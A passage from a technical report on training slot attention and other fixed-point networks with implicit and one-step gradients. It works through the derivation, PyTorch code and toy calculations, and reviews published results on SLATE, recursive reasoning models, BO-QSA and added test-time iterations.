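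$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} = (I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

This is the implicit gradient. The intermediate slots z₁, z₂ and so on don't appear in it, so training doesn't need to store them, and the gradient is the same whether plain iteration or another solver found z*.

The implicit function theorem, which justifies the step, requires f to be continuously differentiable near z* and I − J to be invertible. I − J is invertible unless J has an eigenvalue of 1, meaning a direction that J leaves unchanged. Different orderings of the slots are separate fixed points, but the theorem applies to each one individually, and a loss that ignores slot order gives the same gradient at each. In the two-slot toy model of the previous section, invertibility fails at the merged state when b = 1, where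 one fixed point splits into three.

In practice, programs avoid computing the inverse by searching for a row vector u that satisfies u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z*, then multiplying u by ∂f/∂w. Each trial value of u takes one backward pass through a single iteration. Geng and colleagues mention Jacobians larger than a million by a million, but for slot attention the matrix is only 448 × 448 per image. Inverting it would take roughly 90 million operations, comparable to a few iterations, but building it first would take much more computation because it requires 448 backward passes.

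### The Neumann series

The inverse also has an expansion, the Neumann series, which is the matrix version of 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + …:

$$(I-J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \cdots$$

The term I stands for a weight's effect on the latest update, J for its effect one update earlier, and so on. Geng and colleagues note that the series equals the gradient from unrolling infinitely many iterations, all at the fixed point.

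Multiplying the sum of the first m terms by I − J gives I − Jᵐ. The series therefore converges to the inverse exactly when Jᵐ shrinks to zero, which happens when the spectral radius of J (its largest absolute eigenvalue) is below 1. The same condition makes z* an attractor. It applies only near z*, so it doesn't require a global contraction.

The implicit gradient can exist even where the series doesn't converge. At the toy model's merged state with b = 2, the Jacobian is the scalar 2. The inverse (1 − 2)⁻¹ is −1, while the series 1 + 2 + 4 + … grows without limit. That state is unstable, so this case would rarely arise in training.

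### From a linear system to a single step

Fernando Pineda and Luis Almeida developed this way of training recurrent networks in the late 1980s. They let the network settle, then solved the linear equation for u with a second iterative process. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) revived the idea in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. Their networks output the fixed point of a layer instead of the result of a chosen number of layers. Training uses Broyden's method both to find the fixed point and to solve for the gradient, and it needs to store only the fixed point, the inputs and the layer itself. On language modelling, this cut memory use by up to 88%, with accuracy similar to or slightly better than ordinary layered networks.

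But solving for the gradient is slow. Geng and colleagues report that it took more than 30 Broyden steps in earlier models, and that even a small model of this kind could take weeks to train on the image dataset ImageNet with eight graphics processors. They approximated the inverse by the first few terms of its series, with optional damping, and called the result a phantom gradient. On ImageNet, this made backward passes up to 12 times faster. Total training was 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, and the models performed as well as or better than those trained with the exact gradient.

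The most drastic version keeps only the identity I. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) call it Jacobian-free backpropagation in *JFB*, and it is the one-step gradient that the rest of this report refers to:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} \approx \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^*}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the one-step gradient took 147 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) and reached 93.7% accuracy, while a linear solver took 531 seconds and reached 87.9%. The accuracy gap can't be attributed to the gradients alone, because the solver failed to converge with batch normalisation and Wu Fung and colleagues had to remove it from that network. They also didn't tune the other settings for the solver.

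A gradient with a missing factor can still lower the loss, because gradient descent works with any direction less than 90 degrees away from the exact gradient if the step is small enough. Wu Fung and colleagues prove that the one-step gradient gives such a direction if the update is a contraction with factor γ and the matrix of weight derivatives is well conditioned. The second condition limits κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that weight changes of equal size can have on the slots. Geng and colleagues prove a similar theorem for general approximations. With the identity substituted for the inverse in Geng's condition, both theorems require nearly the same thing, that the norm of J be no larger than about 1/κ². For κ = 10, that is about 0.01.

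Few real networks are likely to meet the condition on κ. Wu Fung and colleagues didn't enforce it and suspect that the worst case rarely occurs in practice. Slot attention also falls outside their theorem because it can't be a global contraction. But the inequality behind the proof involves only the Jacobian J at the fixed point, so a local version of the theorem looks possible if the norm of J is below 1 there.

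A small example with invented numbers shows that convergence of the series is not enough:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-J)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 40 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the series converges. Suppose each of two weights directly shifts one of the two coordinates, and the loss has gradient (1, −1) at the fixed point. The exact gradient for the weights is (2, 38), while the one-step gradient is (1, −1). Their dot product is −36, so a small gradient-descent step using the one-step gradient would increase the loss. The series converges whenever the spectral radius of J is below 1, but its first term can still be inaccurate if J stretches some vectors a lot.

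### The code, and what receives a gradient

Implicit slot attention is slot attention trained with the one-step gradient. In PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, the procedure of Chang and colleagues amounts to this, where `step` is one iteration:

```python
k, v = project_k(inputs), project_v(inputs)

with torch.no_grad():                 # record nothing for the backward pass
    for _ in range(num_iterations):
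        slots = step(slots, k, v)

slots = step(slots.detach(), k, v)    # one more update, recorded as usual
```

PyTorch normally records every operation for backpropagation. The `no_grad` block turns this off for the main loop, which saves memory. The call to `detach` marks the slots as constants, so the gradient stops there. This call is redundant here, but it would be essential without the `no_grad` block, and PyTorch would then record the earlier iterations only to discard them. Chang and colleagues count the change as one extra line of code. That line also adds one update to the forward pass, so a module set to three iterations applies its update four times.

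Chang and colleagues call this the first-order Neumann approximation and label it T = 1. Their series runs from index 0 to T, so T = 1 should give I + J. But the code differentiates one update with its incoming slots held constant, which leaves only the identity term. Wu Fung and colleagues call the same computation zeroth-order. Including the J term requires recording two updates after the `detach`.

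The table lists which parts of the model receive a gradient.

| Part of the model | Unrolled backpropagation | One-step gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | yes | yes |
| Query projection, GRU, MLP | through every iteration | through the last update |
| Key and value projections, encoder | through every iteration | through the last update |
| Mean and spread of the starting slots (μ, σ) | yes | none |

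The encoder still learns because the program computes the keys and values outside the `no_grad` block, and the last update uses them. The gradient leaves out how the features influenced the slots in earlier iterations.

The exact implicit gradient is also zero for the starting slots, because moving a start within the same basin doesn't change where the iterations end. After only three iterations, the start still matters. In the toy model with b = 2, moving a start of 0.1 by 0.01 moves the third position by about 0.04. A method that learns its starting slots therefore needs another way to compute their gradient, which is covered in the next section.

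### Memory and time

Chang and colleagues give the computational requirements of unrolled and one-step training as a function of the number of iterations n. The middle column below adds the exact implicit gradient, computed with a linear solver that takes m steps. *Deep Equilibrium Models* and *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) both describe the implicit gradient's memory use as constant in the number of iterations.

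| Cost | Unrolled | Implicit, linear solver | Implicit, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward time | O(n) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Forward memory | O(n) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Backward time | O(n) | O(m) | O(1) |
| Backward memory | O(n) | O(1) | O(1) |

These entries cover only the iterations. The encoder and decoder add the same amount to every column, and with few iterations they can account for most of the total. If a backward pass through one update takes about as much compute as a forward pass, three unrolled iterations take six passes and the implicit version takes five (three unrecorded updates, one recorded update and one backward pass). With seven iterations, the counts are 14 and nine. The saving becomes large only when a model runs many iterations.

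Constant memory doesn't always make deep equilibrium models the better choice, either. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) reports that networks that repeat one layer a fixed number of times can be more accurate on vision tasks with less computation.

### The toy gradients at b = 2

The two-slot toy model shows how these gradients differ. The numbers in this part are our own unpublished calculations. The rule is still a → tanh(ba), with the sharpness b as the only weight, and at b = 2 the slot settles at a* = 0.9575.

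The derivative of tanh(ba) with respect to a is b(1 − tanh²(ba)), which at the fixed point gives J = 2 × (1 − 0.9575²) = 0.166. The one-step gradient is the direct effect of b on one update, a*(1 − a*²) = 0.080. Dividing this by 1 − J gives the exact implicit gradient, 0.080/0.834 = 0.096. Keeping two terms of the series gives 0.080 × 1.166 = 0.093. The one-step gradient is therefore 83% of the exact value, and the two-term gradient is 97%.

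With a single weight, the one-step gradient always recovers a share 1 − J of the full gradient. This share falls as b approaches the threshold at which the slots merge, so the approximation is least accurate where the slots barely separate. The share is 61% for b = 1.5 and 18% for b = 1.1.

Unrolling three iterations from a start of 0.1 gives a derivative of 0.62, more than six times the exact implicit gradient. This derivative is the sum of b's effects on the three updates, each multiplied by the Jacobians of any later iterations. The effect on the third update contributes 0.224. The effect on the second is 0.170, which the third Jacobian, 1.19, raises to 0.202. The effect on the first is 0.096, which the second and third Jacobians, 1.72 and 1.19, raise to 0.197. The three terms are about the same size because the slots are still moving apart, and each iteration amplifies earlier changes.

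A sharper softmax makes the slots separate faster. After three iterations they have only reached 0.636, so most of the 0.62 comes from this faster separation. At the fixed point, speed no longer matters, and the slot is already close to its maximum of 1, so raising b can increase it only slightly.

| Iteration | Position | Derivative by unrolling | One-step gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
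| 2 | 0.375 | 0.335 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.230 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.126 | 0.084 |
| 7 | 0.957 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| Limit | 0.9575 | 0.096 | 0.080 |

(The 0.096 in the first row matches the limit by coincidence.) The unrolled derivative correctly gives the effect of b on the position after a fixed number of iterations, and it approaches the implicit gradient as that number grows. The right derivative depends on how the model will be used. For a module that always stops after three iterations, 0.62 is correct, and 0.096 is the derivative of a state the module never reaches.

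Two terms are much more accurate than one in the toy, but the evidence that extra terms help real models is mixed. Chang and colleagues tried more terms in SLATE and found that a single term still largely worked best, although most of the longer versions beat unrolled training with the same number of forward iterations. They suspect that extra terms bring back the problem of backpropagating through several iterations. *Is Attention Better Than Matrix Decomposition?* (2021), which builds a network layer from an iterative matrix factorisation, also reports worse results with more terms.

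Two papers on image and sequence generation found the opposite. In *Fixed Point Diffusion Models* (2024), a variant that records a random number of updates instead of one significantly outperformed the one-step gradient. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a similar improvement and suggests that varying the number of updates makes the fixed-point layer more robust. Gradient accuracy is therefore not all that matters. Recording more updates also changes how stable training is, and the effect seems to depend on the architecture.

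### When the slots have not settled

The derivation assumed a fixed point, but trained slot attention may stop short of one, as the 18% residual at the third iteration on COCO suggests. Even then, the code computes the exact gradient of the loss after one update from a frozen set of slots. Training with this gradient makes the update better at improving the slots it receives, but the gradient leaves out how the earlier iterations affected the loss by producing them.

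In the toy example, the fourth row of the table corresponds to implicit slot attention with three unrecorded iterations. The one-step gradient in that row is 0.172, nearly twice the implicit gradient of 0.096 and about a third of the unrolled derivative of 0.509. It approximates neither very well, but all three are positive, meaning that raising b moves the slots further apart.

While the slots are still close together, each iteration multiplies the distance between them by about b, so after n iterations the distance is about bⁿ times its initial value. Each iteration contributes equally to the derivative with respect to b, and the one-step gradient includes only one of these n contributions. If a module's slots are merging when they should separate, the gradient that corrects this is therefore about four times as large with unrolled training over four updates as with the one-step gradient.

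For recurrent networks, this computation is called truncated backpropagation through time, with a window of one step. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) points out that a network trained this way can still learn longer dependencies indirectly, because its recurrent state keeps information from earlier steps even though the gradient doesn't reach them. Slot attention has a similar advantage because its iterations share the same weights, so improving the last update also changes the earlier ones. But the last update receives slots that are already partly sorted, so the module gets no direct training on the nearly random slots that its first iteration receives.

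Wu Fung and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the one-step gradient still lowers the loss if the iteration stops within some distance ε of the fixed point. They don't say how large ε is, so we can't tell from the theorem whether slots that still move by 18% are close enough.

### The dispute over recursive reasoning networks

In 2025 a dispute began over the same approximation in a different kind of model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a small network for solving puzzles. It has 27 million parameters and two modules that update their states repeatedly, one quickly and one slowly. HRM runs in segments. After each segment, the program computes a loss, detaches the states and starts the next segment from them. Within a segment, only the final update of each module receives a gradient. Wang and colleagues justify this with the derivation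 above, including the step that replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I. After training on 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) disputes this justification. Each segment in HRM's experiments has only six module updates, four of them without gradients, and the program doesn't check whether the states have stopped changing. Wang and colleagues plotted shrinking residuals, but for a configuration with many more updates than they used in their experiments. Even there, Jolicoeur-Martineau notes, the slow module's residual stayed well above zero.

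Her alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has a single two-layer network. Each segment has three rounds of seven updates. The first two rounds run without gradients, and backpropagation goes through all of the third.

| Model | Updates per segment | Updates with gradients | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 6 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM with the one-step gradient | 21 | 2 | 56.5% |
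| TRM | 21 | 7 | 87.4% |

The last two rows differ only in the gradient, so the gain of 31 points is evidence against the one-step gradient in this setting, though the comparison doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs. The gain doesn't show that one must backpropagate through every update, because two thirds of the updates in each segment and everything before the segment still receive no gradient. The longer window also uses more memory, and training ran out of memory when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of updates per round.

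Recording only the last four of the seven updates did not help. Replacing the updates with a proper fixed-point solver, which should have made the one-step gradient better justified, slowed training and worsened generalisation. She concludes that reaching a fixed point isn't essential. The solver should have helped if HRM's only problem were stopping too early, so these results suggest that the path to the answer itself provides useful training signal. However, she reports both experiments in only a few sentences, without figures.

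Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether a trained HRM stays at a solution once it has found one. It did on hard puzzles, but on Sudokus with only a row or a single cell missing, it kept its state stable only about 75% of the time and often overwrote a correct answer. They attribute this partly to the one-step gradient, which trains every segment separately to solve a very hard puzzle at once, so the model gets little practice with nearly finished puzzles. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles removed the instability and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. This supports their view that the model lacked practice with easier puzzles, but they didn't change the gradient, so the result doesn't show how much the gradient contributed to the instability.

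*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained one HRM with the one-step gradient and another with backpropagation through each whole segment. Neither developed units that specialised in particular features of the puzzle. The comparison used one random seed and examined internal representations, so it doesn't explain the accuracy gap. *DeepLoop* (2026) describes backpropagating through only the last cycle as typical for this family of models.

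These results conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, who found that SLATE trained better with one recorded update than with seven. The models and tasks differ in ways that could explain this. Recursive reasoners compute a loss after each segment, which trains intermediate states directly, while slot attention has a loss only at the end. The slot update's Jacobian also grew during unrolled training, so a longer gradient path provided more information but made training less stable. Solving a Sudoku may require a particular sequence of deductions, whereas grouping pixels may depend less on the order in which the slots find their objects. The experiments described here don't distinguish between these explanations.

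## What does implicit training improve, and what does it cost?

Chang and colleagues tested implicit slot attention mostly by how well a model can rebuild an image from its slots, rather than by how well the slots separate the objects. Their base model, SLATE, compresses an image into a grid of discrete tokens, and slot attention groups those tokens. A transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time, using the slots as a summary of the image. Chang and colleagues kept SLATE's published code and settings, apart from a smaller image size, and changed only how the model finds the slots and computes their gradient.

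### Reconstruction in SLATE

Their first test compared a baseline that unrolled seven iterations with four combinations of solver and gradient, using four random seeds. The images were 64 × 64 and came from CLEVR-Mirror, a version of CLEVR with a mirror in the scene.

| How the model finds the slots | How it computes the gradient | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | Unrolled backpropagation | Levels off at about 130 |
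| Plain iteration | One step | About ten times lower |
| Broyden's method | One step | About ten times lower |
| Broyden's method | Linear system, solved with Broyden's method | About ten times lower |
| Plain iteration | Linear system, solved with Broyden's method | Less stable than the other three |

The three successful combinations followed the same learning curve, so removing the unrolled gradient seems to have mattered more than what replaced it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the last combination struggled because the linear system becomes harder to solve during training. That can't be the whole explanation, since the combination above it solves the same kind of system without trouble. Perhaps Broyden's method ends closer to a fixed point than plain iteration, and the system is easier to solve there, but they didn't test this.

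They then trained the simplest combination, plain iteration with the one-step gradient, for 250,000 steps on 96 × 96 images from three datasets. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed test images and their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's activations on generated and real images. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | Error, one-step | Error, unrolled | FID, one-step | FID, unrolled |
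|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Mirror | 10.66 | 67.04 | 22.19 | 25.89 |
| ShapeStacks (towers of simple solids) | 108.67 | 312.14 | 34.20 | 34.76 |
| COCO | 1659.15 | 1821.75 | 127.79 | 147.48 |

Implicit training cuts the error to about a sixth of its unrolled value on CLEVR-Mirror and about a third on ShapeStacks, but lowers it by only 9% on COCO. On CLEVR-Mirror, unrolled SLATE sometimes lost an object or changed its colour, even in scenes with only three objects. FID hardly changes on ShapeStacks, probably because a realistic picture of the wrong tower still gets a good FID. The implicit and unrolled versions both rebuilt COCO photographs poorly, and their attention masks covered patches with no obvious relation to objects.

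Seven unrolled iterations are also a weak baseline. With a single iteration, unrolled SLATE trained as stably as the implicit version, and its error on CLEVR was about twice that of implicit SLATE with seven iterations. With seven iterations, unrolled SLATE had about six times the error of implicit SLATE. If the two comparisons used the same set-up, unrolled SLATE apparently does about three times better with one iteration than with seven. On that reading, about a factor of three in the sixfold difference comes from training through the long gradient path, and the remaining factor of two is the benefit of iterating. The factor of two is more interesting because it shows that extra iterations help once the model can train with them.

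Chang and colleagues also removed three common training aids, one at a time. Without gradient clipping, the gradients and the Jacobian norm stayed small in implicit SLATE, but the gradients exploded in unrolled SLATE, which made its masks noisy and later degenerate. Without warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start, unrolled training became unstable every time and implicit training did in one of three seeds. Removing learning rate decay made both versions learn faster, though decay keeps the Jacobian norm down. Chang and colleagues conclude that implicit training generally doesn't need these aids. The evidence for dropping clipping is good, but one unstable run in three is a reason to keep warm-up.

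### How many iterations to train with

With the one-step gradient, SLATE was not sensitive to the number of training iterations, whereas the unrolled version became harder to train as the number rose. Ordinary slot attention has a similar problem with long unrolled training. Locatello and colleagues found that using more than three iterations slowed learning. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* summarises their ablation as showing only a minor benefit from more iterations, but reports a larger effect on Multi-dSprites, a dataset of overlapping coloured shapes, where plain slot attention scored a foreground ARI of 92.2 when trained with three iterations and 81.9 with five. The standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 6.1 points, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong while others were fine.

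*Spotlight Attention* (Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports foreground ARIs of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.34 for three, five and ten iterations on ClevrTex, a variant of CLEVR with textured objects and backgrounds. The paper calls slot attention fragile on this evidence. But the standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.23 over three runs, so the decline could be chance. The paper also describes the iteration count as varying across training and evaluation, so it is unclear whether the count in training or in evaluation matters. With an added preference for compact regions, the scores stayed between 0.54 and 0.65 at every count.

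The penalty might arise because more iterations make the slots themselves worse, or only because they make the unrolled gradient worse. The SLATE results favour the second explanation, because the same forward computation trains well when backpropagation covers only its last update.

### Does it segment better?

Chang and colleagues put the one-step gradient into the original slot attention model, whose decoder produces masks, and judged by eye that the masks were as good as before. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* uses implicit slot attention as a baseline and reports scores for it. The table gives foreground ARI in percent, with the spread over three runs.

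| Dataset | Slot attention | Implicit slot attention |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeStacks | 76 ± 1 | 90 ± 2 |
| ObjectsRoom (rendered rooms with objects) | 79 ± 2 | 85 ± 1 |
| ClevrTex | 62.4 ± 2.3 | 79.0 ± 3.9 |
| ClevrTex, camouflaged objects | 57.5 ± 1.0 | 57.2 ± 13.3 |

These gains are large, but the models in the two columns may differ in more than the gradient. In a separate ablation, every variant had the same encoder and decoder, and the gain on ShapeStacks shrank from 14 points to 1.6 (86.7 for unrolled training, 88.3 for the one-step gradient). The gain was larger on Stanford Dogs, where the task is to separate a dog from the rest of a photograph. There the one-step gradient raised intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area they cover together, from 71.0 to 80.8. The original slot attention architecture had scored 39.6, so the new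 encoder and decoder account for most of the improvement and the gradient for about ten points.

Reconstruction also predicts segmentation poorly on ClevrTex. Implicit slot attention segmented the standard test images 17 points better than slot attention, but its reconstruction error was slightly higher (280 against 254). The sixfold reduction in reconstruction error on CLEVR-Mirror therefore doesn't show that segmentation improved there.

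The paper's transfer tests suggest that implicit training helps partly by avoiding failed runs. The researchers trained models on one set of photographs and tested them on another, scoring average precision. Models trained on YCB, a set of household objects, reached 1.4 on the indoor scenes of ScanNet with unrolled training and 21.6 with the one-step gradient. The unrolled model probably never learned to segment during training. For models trained on ScanNet or COCO, the two gradients gave nearly equal results, with unrolled training slightly ahead in three of the four tests.

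### Changes that nobody has explained

The one-step gradient also changes how SLATE divides an image. Chang and colleagues describe the attention maps of implicit SLATE as more smeared out than those of unrolled SLATE, which stay closer to each object. Sometimes the extra area is the object's shadow, and in other images it is a place where a shadow could fall but doesn't. Storing a shadow with the object that casts it may be sensible, since the model has to reconstruct the whole image, but including an area with no shadow is harder to justify.

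Chang and colleagues also trained implicit and unrolled SLATE with twelve slots, then deleted slots one at a time before decoding. While many slots remained, each deletion cleanly removed one object in both versions. With only one to three left, implicit SLATE produced less coherent pictures than unrolled SLATE. They interpret this as stronger dependence among the slots, but don't know what causes it. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to recombine slots from different scenes, since the appeal of slots is their independence.

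Unrolled SLATE had a worse problem on ShapeStacks, where one slot captured the entire foreground and the others divided the background among them in both seeds of the final evaluation. The query optimization researchers saw the same failure with SLATE at 128 × 128 pixels and used 96 × 96 to avoid it. Chang and colleagues saw it at 96 × 96, so resolution alone doesn't explain the failure.

Their explanation for these differences is that several decompositions of a scene can give an equally low training loss. If so, the gradient influences which one a model learns, and better optimisation won't necessarily lead to the one a person would choose.

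### Property prediction and optimal transport

*Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* has the cleanest comparison of the two gradients outside SLATE, on the CLEVR property task. Optimal transport is the problem of moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. The two normalisations in slot attention amount to one round of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeats them to solve a smoothed version of the transport problem.

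This connection suggests three replacements for the attention step. The first runs more Sinkhorn rounds. The second adds the solution of an exact transport solver, which makes hard assignments and can therefore treat identical slots differently. The third, MESH, adjusts the matching costs with a few gradient steps so that Sinkhorn also produces nearly hard assignments. The researchers trained every version with and without the one-step gradient for the slot iterations. The table gives average precision in percent over five seeds, first with no position requirement and then requiring the predicted position to be within 0.25 units of the true one.

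| Attention step | Any position, unrolled | Any position, one-step | Within 0.25, unrolled | Within 0.25, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 89.1 | 94.3 | 35.4 | 53.1 |
| More Sinkhorn rounds | 95.6 | 98.9 | 41.3 | 83.3 |
| Exact transport | 99.2 | 99.3 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| MESH | 99.2 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |

The one-step gradient scores higher than unrolled training in every row here, and the margin is widest where the task demands precision. In the Sinkhorn row it doubles the score, a larger effect than most architectural changes achieve. But with exact transport and a tolerance of 0.5 units, unrolled training did slightly better, at 97.0 against 95.9. The two versions that make nearly hard assignments gain only about three points, so the gradient may matter most when the assignments are soft, but one task isn't enough to establish that.

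Training time fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 hours on runs of about 2.5 hours (almost ten for the exact solver), so the practical reason to use the one-step gradient here is accuracy.

### Starting slots that learn

Implicit slot attention gives no gradient to the starting slots. This does little harm when they are random samples, but it's a serious problem for a model that replaces the samples with K learned vectors, one per slot. Such vectors could learn to specialise, for example with one of them always ending up on the background. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* calls its solution BO-QSA, for bi-level optimized query slot attention, and it takes one line more than the one-step gradient:

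```python
slots = init                                    # K learned vectors
with torch.no_grad():
    for _ in range(num_iterations):
        slots = step(slots, k, v)

slots = slots.detach() + init - init.detach()   # the value does not change
slots = step(slots, k, v)
```

The added terms cancel in the forward pass, so the slots keep the value that the iterations gave them. In the backward pass, `detach` hides two of the three terms and leaves `init`. The gradient at the input of the last update therefore goes to the starting vectors unchanged, as if the earlier iterations had simply copied the start. This is a straight-through estimator, a standard device for sending gradients past an operation that blocks them. (MESH uses the same device to skip its own inner optimisation, with no loss in performance.)

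The toy model from the previous sections shows how rough the straight-through estimate is. These numbers come from a small calculation, not a published result. With b = 2, a start of 0.1, three unrecorded iterations and one recorded update, a small change in the start changes the final position by 2.13 times as much. The straight-through estimate is 0.54, the Jacobian of the last update alone, so it has the right sign here and about a quarter of the right size. It doesn't approximate the implicit gradient, which is zero for the starting slots.

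The ablation mentioned above tests every combination of two kinds of initialisation and three kinds of gradient. The "covering" score used on ShapeStacks measures overlap and, unlike foreground ARI, penalises masks that extend beyond an object's outline.

| Starting slots | Gradient | Dogs, IoU | Dogs, Dice | ShapeStacks, foreground ARI | ShapeStacks, covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unrolled | 71.0 | 81.9 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
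| Random | One-step | 80.8 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Random | One-step, straight-through | 80.9 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 66.6 |
| Learned | Unrolled | 64.5 | 72.9 | 88.1 | 76.1 |
| Learned | One-step | 59.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Learned | One-step, straight-through | 82.5 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 89.2 |

The researchers conclude that the one-step gradient helps random starts and harms learned ones. The first claim holds on Dogs. The second depends on the row with an average IoU of 59.3, which is inconsistent with the Dice score in the same row. Dice is another overlap score, and for a single image it equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Because this function is concave, the average Dice over many images can't exceed the value the formula gives for the average IoU. An average IoU of 59.3 allows a Dice of at most 74.5, but the table gives 77.6, which would need an IoU of at least 63.4. The other five rows pass this check.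 Unless the two columns average over images in different ways, one of the two numbers is wrong.

If the IoU is the wrong figure, the one-step gradient may be no worse than unrolled training for learned starts on Dogs. On ShapeStacks, it gives a lower foreground ARI but a higher covering score than unrolling. The evidence that it is worse than unrolling for learned starts is therefore weak. It's much clearer that "learned" starts do far worse than random ones under the one-step gradient with three iterations. Calling them learned is misleading, because no gradient reaches them. Apart from some noise that fades out early in training, the model starts every image from the same arbitrary vectors.

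More iterations make up for the bad start. With seven training iterations, this variant reaches the 80.5 mentioned earlier, which matches random starts. So the one-step gradient can train the update well from a poor start, given enough iterations. A good start mostly gives the same result with fewer iterations.

The ablation's large differences in covering score are less reliable than they seem. With random starts, switching to the one-step gradient lowers the score from 84.8 to 76.8, which looks like the smearing that Chang and colleagues saw. But the paper's main results give the same method, implicit slot attention, a covering score of 0.85 on the same dataset. The two scores for this method differ by about eight points, as much as the supposed effect, and the ablation has no error bars.

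Another of the paper's experiments casts doubt on its view that good starting vectors work by bringing the iterations closer to the fixed point. The experiment set each starting vector to the running mean of the slots it led to, which should, on average, place it close to the end of the iterations. This version scored a foreground ARI of 7.5 on ShapeStacks, or 51.4 with slower updates, against 92.9 for the straight-through estimator. The researchers found that averaging produces a mean representation of the dataset, which is useless for telling objects apart. Being near the fixed point on average evidently isn't enough, because useful starting vectors also have to differ from one another in ways that split the features. Training on the loss can produce those differences.

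Learned starts may also speed up training. The researchers put BO-QSA into uORF, a model that decomposes three-dimensional scenes, and changed nothing else. On a dataset of rooms with chairs, foreground ARI after 600 epochs was 94.6 with BO-QSA and 18.8 without it. After 1,200 epochs the scores were 93.8 and 91.8. Because BO-QSA changes both the starts and the gradient, this comparison can't separate their effects.

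Learned starts do not always clearly improve on random ones. On Multi-dSprites, *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* reports 93.0 for learned starts and 92.2 for random ones, a difference within the spread of the runs.

### What current models use

Chang and colleagues point out that PARTS, a segmentation model from 2021, already stopped the gradient before the last iteration, though without a theoretical explanation. Recent work still does this, often with learned initial slots. In *MetaSlot*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use BO-QSA as the default grouping module in all of their baselines, including reimplementations of SLATE and of DINOSAUR, a model that reconstructs DINO features instead of pixels. They describe BO-QSA as the most advanced publicly available module of its kind.

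Their own module runs slot attention twice. The first pass finds slots, matches them to a stored set of object prototypes and removes duplicates. The second pass starts from the remaining prototypes. Gradients flow only through the last iteration of the second pass. The prototypes are updated with a running average of the final slots, so the module uses no straight-through estimator for the initial slots. Similar averaging failed for BO-QSA, but this module has 512 prototypes, and each averages only the slots that matched it.

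Liu and colleagues also compared the modules directly, within DINOSAUR on COCO and with features from the pretrained network DINOv2.

| Module | ARI, all pixels | Foreground ARI | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 17.2 ± 0.2 | 38.6 ± 0.6 | 27.7 ± 0.4 |
| BO-QSA | 18.2 ± 1.0 | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 28.3 ± 0.5 |
| MetaSlot | 22.4 ± 0.3 | 40.3 ± 0.5 | 29.5 ± 0.2 |

With strong pretrained features, BO-QSA scores 3.6 points lower than slot attention on foreground ARI and about half a point higher on overlap. It does not repeat its ten-point gains on Dogs, probably because these features leave less room for a better gradient to help. They also narrowed the gap between the full module and simple clustering on Pascal VOC.

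One group's defaults don't establish common practice in the field, and unrolling remains a reasonable choice for a model with three iterations. Many video and image models use three or fewer, and the instability that motivated implicit training is much milder with three than with the seven that Chang and colleagues unrolled. The one-step gradient is most useful for training with many iterations or when unrolled runs sometimes fail.

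## What happens to segmentation when iterations are added at test time?

Every iteration of slot attention applies the same update with the same weights, so a user can run a model trained with three iterations for five or seven at test time without changing anything else. The training loss was not computed on the slots from these extra iterations, so only an experiment can show whether they segment the image well.

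Because slot attention repeats the same update, the slots after the first iteration of a three-iteration run are exactly what a one-iteration run would return from the same initial slots. Recording the masks at each iteration therefore also shows how the model segments with fewer iterations.

### More iterations on CLEVR

Locatello and colleagues trained their object discovery model on CLEVR6 with three iterations and seven slots, then froze it and raised the number of iterations. Foreground ARI rose significantly above the 98.8% that the model reaches with three. Extra iterations helped more when they ran the frozen model with eleven slots on CLEVR10, where scenes have up to ten objects. They plot both results without giving the values.

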